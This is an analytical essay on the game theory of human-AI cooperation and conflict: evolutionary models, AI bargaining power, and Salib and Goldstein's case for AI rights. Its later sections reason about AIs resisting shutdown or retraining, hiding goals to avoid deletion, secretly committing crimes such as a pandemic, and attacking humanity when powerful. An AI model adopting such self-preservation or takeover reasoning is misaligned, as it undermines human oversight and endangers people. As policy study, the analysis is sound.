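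Neglect could end without any cluster of cooperators. Suppose some humans would never help an AI first but would help one that had just helped them. While no AI helps first, they act the same as humans who would always refuse, so their numbers can grow unnoticed. An AI that helps first and overlooks one refusal gains 17 with a human who reciprocates. With a human who always refuses, it helps twice for nothing and loses 1.9. It gains on average if more than about 10% of humans would reciprocate.

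Indirect invasion also threatens exploitation, which clusters could not break. As long as every AI keeps working, humans who would give in to a stoppage and agree to equal terms behave the same as those who would hold out. An AI that stops for one round and then insists on equal terms gets 18 from a human who gives in and 0 from one who holds out, compared with 5 if it keeps working. An AI therefore gains on average by stopping if more than about 28% of humans would give in. Once some AIs stop, the humans who give in do better than those who hold out.

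Equality has the same weak point, since AIs that would accept less under pressure look like those that wouldn't. But a human who presses for exploitative terms risks a relationship worth 20 to get one worth 22.5, counting the lost round. Pressing is worthwhile only if at least about 89% of AIs would give in. With these invented payoffs, drift is therefore more likely to end exploitation than to end equality.

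*Are there really no evolutionarily stable strategies in the iterated prisoner's dilemma?* reviews 15 years of such proofs and notes that they make it hard to predict which strategies will last. Allowing players to make mistakes can give firmer predictions. *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* shows that a pure strategy can be evolutionarily stable if there is always some chance of a mistake and the strategy is the best reply to itself after every possible history. Mistakes expose the kind of harmful variants that went undetected in Choi and Huhh's game. But always refusing is the best reply to someone who always refuses, so mistakes can protect neglect as well as cooperation.

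In the 1990s, Jonathan Bendor and Piotr Swistak responded differently to the proofs of instability. They agreed that no strategy is perfectly stable, but argued that some are much harder to dislodge than others. They measured this by the smallest share of the population a strategy needs to withstand any invader. For strategies that never defect first but retaliate, this share approaches one half as players become more patient, and no strategy can do better. For permanent defection, it approaches the whole population.

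The harvest game shows why defection does so badly. When δ is 0.9 and agents meet at random, reciprocators can overturn refusal if they make up about 5.6% of the population, so refusers are safe only if they make up more than 94%. Reciprocators can't be safe with less than half the population, because an invader might recognise its own kind by some signal, cooperate with it and refuse everyone else. If the invaders and the reciprocators were equal in number, they would do equally well.

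This reply gives some reason to doubt that neglect would last, but little reason to doubt that exploitation would. Bendor and Swistak compare strategies in a single population whose members all have the same payoffs, and the strategies they find fragile are those that waste the gains from cooperation. When one population exploits another, the two can still produce most of those gains but divide them unfairly.

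A little clustering makes cooperation much more durable. In 2012 van Veelen, García and two colleagues simulated the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with no limit on the possible strategies. When agents met at random, the population alternated between cooperation and defection, with more time in defection, because indirect invasions ended every equilibrium. When agents were slightly more likely to meet their own kind, the population cooperated most of the time, using conditional strategies. A community of humans and AIs that reciprocate might therefore outlast a scattered population of equally fair people. But the simulation had only one kind of agent, so it doesn't show whether humans and AIs would form such a community together or separately.

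### Populations that mix humans and AI

A few recent models put AI agents into a human population. *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues, 2026) uses the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a share of some money and a receiver accepts or refuses. If the receiver refuses, both get nothing. There are 100 human proposers and 100 human receivers. Proposers offer either a half or a tenth, and receivers either insist on a half or accept anything. Humans tend to copy people in their own role who earn more, while the AI agents never change their strategies.

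Strict AI receivers, who refuse any offer below a half, promote fairness far more than generous AI proposers, who always offer a half. Generous proposers give human receivers no reason to insist on a half, because people who would accept a tenth get the same offer. Strict receivers make low offers fail, so human proposers learn to offer more. When people copy the successful only loosely, one strict receiver is enough to make both human proposers and human receivers fair. When people almost always copy whoever earns more, it takes about 58 strict receivers, and no number of generous proposers is enough.

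Song and colleagues then let AI proposers discriminate. These agents offer a half only to receivers who would refuse less, and a tenth to the rest, so receivers begin to benefit from insisting on a half. About eight of these agents are enough even when copying is strict. Their advantage depends on two conditions that may not hold outside the model. The AI has to know in advance what each receiver will accept, and fairness has to bring a high payoff compared with a low offer. Across all the payoffs tested, the discriminating agents produced complete fairness in about half the cases, compared with about 88% for combinations of the two simpler types.

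A strict receiver behaves like an AI that insists on equal terms, and the result suggests that insisting teaches humans more than generosity does. But designers fix what the AI agents in this model do, and the agents' earnings matter only when humans decide whom to copy. So a strict receiver that turns down a tenth gives up money it has no use for. An AI system with interests of its own might accept the tenth, as people who need money often do.

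Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, study AI that acts for people in their dealings with one another. Each person picks either a moral AI, which can only cooperate, or an unconstrained one, which can also defect. Two people see each other's choice of AI and then play a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma. Some people are selfish. Others are conditional cooperators, who get extra satisfaction from mutual cooperation and will cooperate if they think the other person is likely enough to do the same. Nobody can see which type a stranger is.

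Ao and Wu give an example with the same payoffs as Axelrod and Hamilton (5, 3, 1 and 0), plus an extra 3 for a conditional cooperator when both players cooperate. Without AI, nobody cooperates unless at least half of the population are conditional cooperators. Moral AI lowers this threshold to one sixth, because choosing it proves that a person will cooperate, so other conditional cooperators cooperate in return.

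Moral AI makes cooperation possible, but selfish people see the same proof and take advantage of it. Suppose 40% of people are conditional cooperators. By Ao and Wu's formulas, 70% of these cooperators choose moral AI, which is 28% of the population. Selfish people then earn about 2.1 on average and conditional cooperators about 1.3, leaving out the extra satisfaction. If higher earners become more common over time, for example because others imitate them, the share of conditional cooperators falls until it reaches one sixth, where nobody wants moral AI any more.

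Two imperfections change where the decline stops. If people can see only half of the time which AI the other person uses, moral AI is less useful and people give it up sooner, when a third of the population are still conditional cooperators. If a moral AI fails to bind its user one time in ten, it becomes slightly more attractive, because the user can sometimes defect against someone who trusted the label. The decline then continues to about 15.5%.

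The decline can stop altogether if people can turn down a partner after seeing which AI the partner uses. In one equilibrium, everybody picks moral AI and refuses to deal with anybody who doesn't. Selfish people pick it too, since otherwise nobody would deal with them, and both types earn the same. Fair AIs needed the same choice of partners to break up exploitation. Ao and Wu also find equilibria in which people can refuse partners and selfish people still do better, so the right to refuse doesn't guarantee a good outcome here either.

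The moral AI in this model is also a tool with no preferences or payoffs, so humans can neither include nor exclude it, and the model is only indirectly relevant to exclusion. A society that wanted to treat AI systems fairly would need enough people who care about reciprocity, and AI that always cooperates could make such people rarer by making them easy to take advantage of. Ao and Wu assume that earnings drive this change in preferences and don't test it on data, so whether it would happen in humans is an open question.

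Ao and Wu compare their model with two from 2024. In one, by Zimmaro and colleagues, humans play a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma with AI agents that either always cooperate or cooperate only with cooperative partners. The two designs can affect human cooperation differently, but the agents are again included to influence humans. In the other, by Ely and Szentes, machines containing AI copy themselves, and AI that promotes its own copying can spread at the expense of useful production, especially if humans can't fully see what it does. This comes closer to giving AI a payoff of its own, in the sense that biologists give one to songbirds, because the number of copies determines which kind of AI becomes common.

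Experiments with language models can assign payoffs directly. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told six AI agents to maximise their own points in four games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and a public goods game. Each agent played with every other agent and with copies of itself. On a scale from 0% (everyone defects) to 100% (everyone cooperates), the agents scored about 7% in one-off games and 59% when they played repeatedly with the same partners, with an 80% chance of another round each time.

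Tewolde and colleagues then calculated what would happen if users gradually moved to whichever agent scored best. In one-off games cooperation fell to about 2%, because the more cooperative agents did badly and disappeared. In repeated games it rose to 99%. Agents that were good at reciprocity did well with one another and displaced the rest, much as in Axelrod and Hamilton's argument. Axelrod and Hamilton's calculation, applied to this version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, implies that reciprocators need to meet one another in about one encounter in six to spread.

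The agents did much worse when partners changed after every round, even though each could see a record of its partner's past actions. Average scores were 32% with a short record and 23% with one that also covered the partner's earlier partners. With changing partners, they cooperated less with agents that had cooperated in the last round than with agents that had no record. A cluster of AI agents like these would need stable partnerships to hold together, because reputation alone did little to make them cooperate. Newer models may handle reputation better.

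The points are payoffs only because the instructions define them that way, and the experiment had no human players who could exclude the agents or share with them. Mutual defection also remained an equilibrium in every version of the games.

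## How AI's bargaining power changes which equilibria exist

Bargaining power changes which equilibria a game has, while focal points, accidents and clusters select among the existing ones. Humans can't hold an AI system to an arrangement that gives it less than its floor, however old the convention behind it is. If AI's floor rises, exclusion that used to be stable can become impossible.

### How AI's floor limits what humans can take

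AI's floor in the harvest game has mostly been 0 so far. The table shows the most that humans can get at different levels of AI's floor, with the humans' floor kept at 0. The figures are invented, and patient humans can get as close to them as they like but can't reach them.

| AI's floor | Most that humans can get | Arrangement at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3 | AI always helps, humans never do |
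| 0 | 2.67 | AI always helps, humans help in one round in three |
| 1 | 2.33 | AI always helps, humans help in two rounds in three |
| 2 | 2 | Both always help |
| 2.67 | 0 | Humans always help, AI helps in one round in three |

If AI's floor is 2 or lower, humans can meet it by helping more often. Each extra round of help lowers their payoff by 1 and raises AI's by 3. Above 2, humans are already helping in every round, so AI can gain only by helping less. Each round of help it withholds raises its payoff by 1 and lowers humans' by 3. If AI's floor is above 2.67, no deal suits both, because any terms that meet it leave humans worse off than refusing.

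An AI system that discounts the future needs somewhat more than its floor. When a random draw decides whether humans help, humans must leave AI at least f + (1 − δ)/δ if its floor is f, compared with (1 − δ)/δ if its floor is 0. If δ is 0.9, exploitation that leaves AI 0.2 a round stops being an equilibrium once f passes about 0.09, and exploitation that leaves it 0.5 stops being one once f passes about 0.39. A modest alternative is enough to rule out the harshest terms, but humans can respond with slightly better terms that are still far from equal.

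Neglect survives at any floor, and a good alternative only makes it easier for AI to bear.

The human floor can also change. If AI could take 1 unit of payoff per round from humans who refused to help it, their floor would fall to −1, and patient AI could get almost all their help without giving anything in return.

### What raises AI's floor and what lowers it

If a rival employer offers an AI system terms worth 1 a round, its floor with its present employer rises to 1, provided it can leave. Property can also raise the floor, since an AI with its own computing power could pursue its goals without working for anyone. But neither helps a system whose owner controls the machines it runs on and won't let it leave. Easy copying also weakens competition between employers, since a company that can run another thousand copies of a model has little need to outbid anyone for a particular copy.

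Shutdown and retraining lower the minimum payoff an AI system will accept. Salib and Goldstein (2026) point out in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that a system can't achieve its goal after humans turn it off, and that giving it a different goal is nearly as bad by the standard of the old one. If an AI system would rather work unpaid than face either, humans can get close to the full payoff of 3 per round.

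Salib and Goldstein, a legal scholar and a philosopher, describe how present law limits the payoff an AI can guarantee itself. An owner may copy, modify or delete its system, take whatever the system earns, break any promise made to it, and forbid it from dealing with anyone else.

Owning property gives little protection to someone whom others are free to harm. Salib and Goldstein cite the Portuguese Inquisition, which took all its victims' assets and used them to find more victims. Wealthy merchants of Jewish descent became attractive targets, and foreign merchants grew reluctant to trade with anyone in Portugal. For this reason they propose giving AIs three rights together, all of which corporations already have: to make contracts, to own property, and to sue people who cause harm.

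### A game in which each side can attack

Salib and Goldstein focus mainly on human safety. They consider AIs that have goals conflicting with human goals, can plan around what others will do, and have at least moderate power. Humans and AIs each choose to attack or ignore the other. The table gives the human payoff first.

| | AIs attack | AIs ignore humans |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
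| **Humans ignore AIs** | 0, 5000 | 3000, 3000 |

An attack by humans includes shutting AIs down, retraining them or taking total control of them, and an attack by AIs includes anything that permanently stops humans from pursuing their own goals. Salib and Goldstein assume that neither side would launch a partial attack, because a surviving opponent could regroup and strike back.

Attacking is better whatever the other side does (5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side doesn't attack, and 1,000 instead of 0 if it does), so this is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Both attack and get 1,000 each, when they would have got 3,000 each if neither had attacked.

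Humans have a commercial reason to attack. A company whose AI shares 40% of its goals would rather replace it with one that shares 80%. Threatening the AI with fines or criminal penalties would not deter it, because a system that already expects deletion has nothing left to lose. The harvest game has the same problem, since humans can't discipline an AI that already receives the lowest payoff they can impose.

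Salib and Goldstein say that the exact payoffs don't matter as long as their order stays the same, and acknowledge that the order could be different. If a one-sided attack were worth less than 3,000, perhaps because each side needed the other's work, ignoring each other would be an equilibrium even without new rights. If mutual attack left both sides with less than 0, the equilibria would be for one side to attack and the other to give way. Salib and Goldstein focus on the Prisoner's Dilemma partly because it is the hardest case, which is a better reason to test a remedy on it than to believe that humans and AIs will be in one.

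### Why a right not to be deleted may not prevent conflict

Many proposals for AI rights are meant to protect a system's wellbeing, for example by forbidding its owner to delete it. Salib and Goldstein represent such a right as a legal penalty that makes humans treat AIs less harshly. If humans exploit AIs and the AIs obey, the penalty lowers the humans' payoff from 5,000 to 3,500 and raises the AIs' payoff from 0 to 1,500.

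With these numbers, AIs would rather obey than attack (1,500 against 1,000), and humans would rather exploit AIs than leave them alone (3,500 against 3,000). The only equilibrium is exploitation with a guarantee against the worst treatment. Leaving AIs alone would be kinder but dangerous, because the AIs could then get 5,000 by attacking.

The arrangement works only within a narrow range. The right transfers an amount t from humans to AIs, and a one-sided attack is worth W. AIs obey only if t is above 1,000, and humans prefer exploitation to leaving AIs alone only if W − t is above 3,000, so both conditions can hold only if W is above 4,000. Salib and Goldstein give an example in which W is 3,999 and no transfer can prevent conflict.

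They also doubt that AIs would believe the promise. Whatever AIs gain from the right, humans lose, so humans always have a reason to withdraw it. AIs that expect this face the original game again, so they attack. Growing AI power makes the problem worse because it gives humans a reason to strike while they still can. Political scientists call this a Thucydides Trap, after the historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's fear of Athens's growing power.

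This objection is weaker than it looks, because an AI could withhold its work to punish humans who withdraw a right. Salib and Goldstein conclude that wellbeing rights collapse by modeling them as a game with a known last round, but they let trade continue indefinitely. If both kinds of right were modeled as indefinitely repeated games, the gap between them would be smaller. Trade would still have an advantage, because it gives humans something to lose as well.

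### How many deals peace requires

Trade can also be a Prisoner's Dilemma. In Salib and Goldstein's example, a buyer and a seller each get 3 if one pays and the other delivers, and 1 if neither does. A buyer who takes the goods without paying gets 5 and leaves the seller with 0. Courts change these payoffs by making whoever cheats pay damages, so both get 2 if only one keeps the bargain. Each then does best by keeping the bargain, whatever the other does.

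Humans and AIs couldn't use a contract to rule out war, because a successful attack might leave no court to enforce it. But they could make many small contracts. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for some computing time, and then design another in return for more.

Salib and Goldstein combine the two games. In each round, the two sides can trade, gaining 3 each, or either side can attack, which ends the game. Attacking a trading partner is worth 5,000, so trade is worth more if it lasts at least 1,667 rounds (1,667 × 3 = 5,001).

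The calculation leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean more rounds before trade wins, but an endless series of deals is worth only 3/(1 − δ). If δ is 0.999, that comes to 3,000, and no number of rounds is enough. Trade can beat a one-sided attack only if

3/(1 − δ) > 5,000, or δ > 0.9994

How patient the two sides must be depends on how often they trade. If they trade once a day, they need to value a gain next year at about 80% of the same gain this year, as many people and companies do, but if they trade once a year, they need to be almost perfectly patient. The argument therefore works much better for an economy full of small transactions than for a few large agreements between governments and AIs.

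Another assumption is that an attacker ends up with 5,000 in total, no matter how many deals came before, so attacking forfeits past gains. In reality, a vaccine an AI has already delivered would still work after humans attacked the AI. If attackers keep past gains, only future trade deters an attack, and a long peaceful history gives no protection if both sides can see the end of trade coming. The discounted version avoids this problem because the trade still to come is worth the same after every deal.

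Whether trade deters an attack also depends on how the gains are divided. Suppose each deal paid what the harvest game pays. Under inclusion, both sides get 2 a round and need a δ above 0.9996 to prefer trade to attacking. Under exploitation, humans get 2.6 and AI gets 0.2, so AI would need a δ above 0.99996, which means more than 25,000 rounds of trade to gain as much as from attacking. A legal right to trade therefore makes humans much safer if AI gets a good share of the gains.

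Some evidence from humans suggests that trade reduces violence. Salib and Goldstein cite a study that found less religious conflict today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had a history of trading with each other. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who were given Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade became more likely to vote for peace. A review of research on trade and war found about twice as many studies linking trade to peace as finding the opposite. These findings make the mechanism plausible, but in none of these cases could one side expect to soon be able to do all of the other's work itself.

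### Trade as a stag hunt

Mutual attack remains an equilibrium even when trade is worth more than 5,000, because if AIs attack, humans get 1,000 by attacking and 0 by offering to trade. Salib and Goldstein recognise that this makes the combined game a stag hunt.

Let T be the total value of trade to each side, and p the probability that the other side will trade. Trading is worth pT on average, and attacking is worth 5,000p + 1,000(1 − p). Trading is therefore better if

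p > 1,000/(T − 4,000)

| Number of deals, without discounting | Total value of trade | How likely the other side must be to trade |
|---|---|---|
| 1,667 | 5,001 | 99.9% |
| 2,000 | 6,000 | 50% |
| 4,000 | 12,000 | 12.5% |
| 10,000 | 30,000 | 3.8% |

At 1,667 deals, trade is an equilibrium, but few would risk choosing it. Trade becomes risk-dominant only when its total value passes 6,000, which requires more than 2,000 deals or, with discounting, a δ above 0.9995. When the total value is between 5,000 and 6,000, attacking is risk-dominant even though both sides would do best by trading.

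Salib and Goldstein argue that risk dominance favours trade because trade is worth far more than conflict. That holds for a long relationship, but in their own three-round example neither trading nor attacking is risk dominant. Each side gets 12 if both trade throughout, 10 if it attacks a trading partner, 2 if both attack and 0 if only the other attacks. Against an opponent equally likely to trade or attack, trading and attacking are both worth 6 on average. A fourth round of trade would break the tie in favour of trading.

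AIs' expectations about what humans will do therefore matter as much as the payoffs. Salib and Goldstein suggest that AI rights could serve as a coordinating signal, as other laws do, by showing that humans understand the gains from trade and intend to pursue them. They favour granting rights while AIs are still weak. Humans could take everything a weak AI produces, so they would be unlikely to share the gains unless they were seriously committed to trade.

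But Salib and Goldstein also argue that early rights carry little risk, because humans would probably override them if AIs did something frightening. The easier it is to override a right, the less AIs can learn from it about how humans will behave in a crisis. Rights that courts had upheld against powerful owners for years would be a stronger signal than a newly passed statute.

### Weak, middling and very powerful AI

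Salib and Goldstein divide AI systems into three bands of power. Humans can reliably control weak systems, no matter how much their goals conflict. Middling systems have roughly human abilities, give or take a wide margin. They have some chance of escaping human control but would risk a great deal in a fight. Very powerful systems could reliably defeat humanity and might need nothing from it.

Exclusion holds when AI is weak. An AI that can't leave, resist or harm anyone has a low floor, and humans can exploit it without fear of conflict. Giving it rights would do little for human safety because there is little danger to reduce. When AI is moderately powerful, exclusion leads to conflict, at least in the model, because attacking becomes the best choice for both sides. When AI is very powerful, human choices about rights no longer matter much. If the AI's alternative to dealing with humans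 is good enough, no deal suits both sides, as in the harvest game when the AI's floor is above 2.67.

Salib and Goldstein put today's systems in the weak band because, for example, humans can turn off GPT-4 instantly. They also say that an AI is not really weak if it can gather power by persuading people to help it or by copying itself across the internet. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that some of their agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests. These incidents make it harder to say that humans reliably control current systems, even though the companies could step in afterwards.

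Moving from one band to the next may be the most dangerous time. Salib and Goldstein use the example of a war that would destroy 20% of all resources and that each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can expect to get 40% of the resources by fighting, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives each of them more than 40%.

Now suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI has a 20% chance of winning a war today and will soon have a 70% chance. Fighting now is worth 64% of today's resources to humans, who have an 80% chance of winning the 80% that survives. If they wait, fighting will be worth 56% to AI, so humans can get at most 44% in a later division. They do better by attacking early, although a war destroys resources that the two sides could have shared.

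Trade can remove this incentive only by making the total larger. Waiting is worthwhile only if 44% of the later total exceeds 64% of today's, so the total has to grow by more than about 45%. If AI bargains as hard as it can and leaves humans 24%, the total has to grow by about 167%. Salib and Goldstein argue that rights that create gains for both sides avoid the Thucydides Trap. In this example, they avoid it only if the gains from trade grow fast enough to offset the shift in power.

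### Many humans and many AIs

Salib and Goldstein model humanity as one player and AIs as another. This simplification comes from standard models of war, which treat a country as a single decision-maker. They think it may even be accurate for AI at first, because millions of copies with identical goals could act as a single player.

It is less accurate for humans. Salib and Goldstein note that a company that shuts down a misaligned AI keeps the benefit, while most of the risk of retaliation falls on everyone else. Suppose a shutdown gains the company 10 but carries a 1% chance of a conflict that would take 5,000 from humanity. The expected loss is 50, so humanity as a whole would avoid the shutdown. But a company that bears only a hundredth of that loss expects to lose only 0.5, so it goes ahead.

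This strengthens the case for law, because a law can bind the company. Salib and Goldstein argue that even if everybody would gain from recognising AI contracts, a judge is unlikely to enforce one against the written law, and a company is unlikely to give an obsolete model its own bank account unless it has to.

Having many AIs also makes an attack more likely. If 1,000 independent AIs each had a 0.1% chance of attacking in a given year, the chance of at least one attack that year would be about 63%. Peace could survive this only if humans punished the attacker and kept trading with the rest. To do that, they would have to tell AIs apart, just as enforcing an embargo requires knowing who broke it.

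### When human work is no longer worth buying

The argument for trade fails if humans have nothing to sell. AIs might want to buy land, chips or power stations from humans, but once they own these resources, they gain from peace only if human work is useful to them.

Salib and Goldstein expect AIs to eventually overtake humans at every task AIs value. Even then, humans could have a comparative advantage, meaning they give up less than AIs do by spending time on a task. In one of their examples, a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her taxes in half an hour, while her accountant takes an hour and charges $300. She still hires the accountant, because doing the taxes herself would lose her $500 of legal work.

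An AI system can copy itself, so it is less likely than the lawyer to run short of time. Salib and Goldstein expect it to run short of chips or energy instead. They imagine an AI whose only goal is to find prime numbers. If it is short of chips, it gains by paying humans to maintain its servers, because humans can do that without using its chips. If it is short of energy, it competes with humans, who need energy to live, and it would do better by taking over the world's power supply and letting them starve.

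Comparative advantage guarantees only that some trade can benefit both sides, but peace in the combined game requires trade to be worth more than 5,000. An AI could gain from hiring humans and still gain more by taking the resources they live on. Salib and Goldstein reply that humans who are losing a conflict can destroy what the winner wants to seize. An AI would have to be extremely powerful to ignore both the risk of war and the value of human work.

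Expecting trade to end can give humans reason to attack AIs long before it does, while the AIs are still willing to trade. Suppose that after each deal there is some chance that human work becomes worthless and humans get nothing from then on. If humans don't otherwise discount the future, trade is worth 3 divided by that chance, so they prefer it to a one-sided attack only if the chance is below 0.06% per deal, which is a risk of about 20% a year with one deal a day.

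Salib and Goldstein hope that humans can adapt, because AIs would have reason to tell people which skills they wanted to buy and to develop technology that made human work more useful. Laws could also stop AIs from improving at some of the tasks that humans do. But Salib and Goldstein concede that human advantages might disappear within years rather than decades, which may be faster than people can retrain.

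### Whether AIs with rights would obey the law

Matthew Barnett builds on this argument in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He expects AI agents with goals of their own to appear before any AI is powerful enough to take over the world. If humans can modify or delete such an agent as soon as it reveals its goals, it has a strong reason to hide them. An agent that could own property and make contracts would have less reason to hide its goals, and could bargain openly for what it wanted.

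Barnett adds that this freedom would take little from humans if AIs turned out to share human goals, because such AIs could give their income to people. He doesn't want humans to abandon control, and he accepts some limits on what AIs may do.

A commenter on the post compared this to stopping burglary by handing over the money. The commenter argued that wherever the legal limits are set, an AI that wants something they forbid will look for ways to get it. With property rights, AIs would no longer need to conceal property, but they don't fall ill, so some could still benefit from secretly starting a pandemic.

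Barnett replied that people with conflicting goals usually manage to live in peace. He cited a 1995 article by the political scientist James Fearon, which attributes war between rational parties to failed bargaining and not simply to different values. Barnett argued that even an AI that wanted only to make as many paperclips as possible would usually do better by buying and manufacturing them legally than by stealing them and risking deactivation. He accepted that this wouldn't restrain an AI whose goal was stealing itself, but he thought such AIs would be rare.

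The commenter's example makes it possible to see what the disagreement depends on. An AI could double its wealth by starting a pandemic, and has a 40% chance of getting caught. Suppose that it loses everything if caught. Its expected wealth is then 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 times its present wealth, so the crime is worthwhile. But suppose it also expects legal earnings in the future, worth F times its present wealth, which it would lose if caught. Obeying the law is better when

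1 + F > 0.6 × (2 + F), or F > 0.5

Rights can deter this AI from secret crimes if they give it good enough prospects. An AI with poor prospects would still take the risk, and so would one that was much less likely to be caught. The commenter is right that the choice between trading and open war leaves out secret crimes. Rights make it possible to punish an AI for such crimes, but only if someone catches it.

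### Whether rights would make AI too powerful

An AI that can own things can also buy chips, influence or weapons. Salib and Goldstein describe a scenario in which humans grant rights to a moderately powerful AI and avoid a war they might have won. The AI grows rich, becomes powerful enough to need nothing from humans, and then attacks when they have no chance of winning.

They reply that rights can only delay or prevent conflict, since without them an attack by a middling AI is practically certain. This depends heavily on the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose humans would lose half of all wars against a middling AI and every war against a very powerful one. Let c be the chance of war without rights, and r the chance that an AI with rights becomes very powerful and attacks. Leaving aside any other wars, rights make defeat less likely only if r is below c/2. That threshold is 50% if war is certain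 without rights, but only 10% if the chance of war is 20%. Someone who thinks humans could exclude middling AIs for a long time without a war should therefore be much more cautious about granting rights.

To keep r low, Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. The law could forbid AIs to invest in weapons or political influence, or to improve their own abilities without human oversight, and could require them to record how they use computing power. Penalties would have to reflect how much closer a violation brought the AI to being uncontrollable, even if the violation had harmed no one yet. AIs would have no right to copy themselves freely and no general right to privacy, since secrecy would make their power harder for humans to judge.

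Humans could also preserve their own ability to make war harmful to AIs. Salib and Goldstein suggest an emergency system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips after an attack. This could harm AIs severely but people much less, because people do most of their ordinary computing on other hardware. An imperfect system might be enough, since it only has to make attacking worth less to AIs than continuing to trade.
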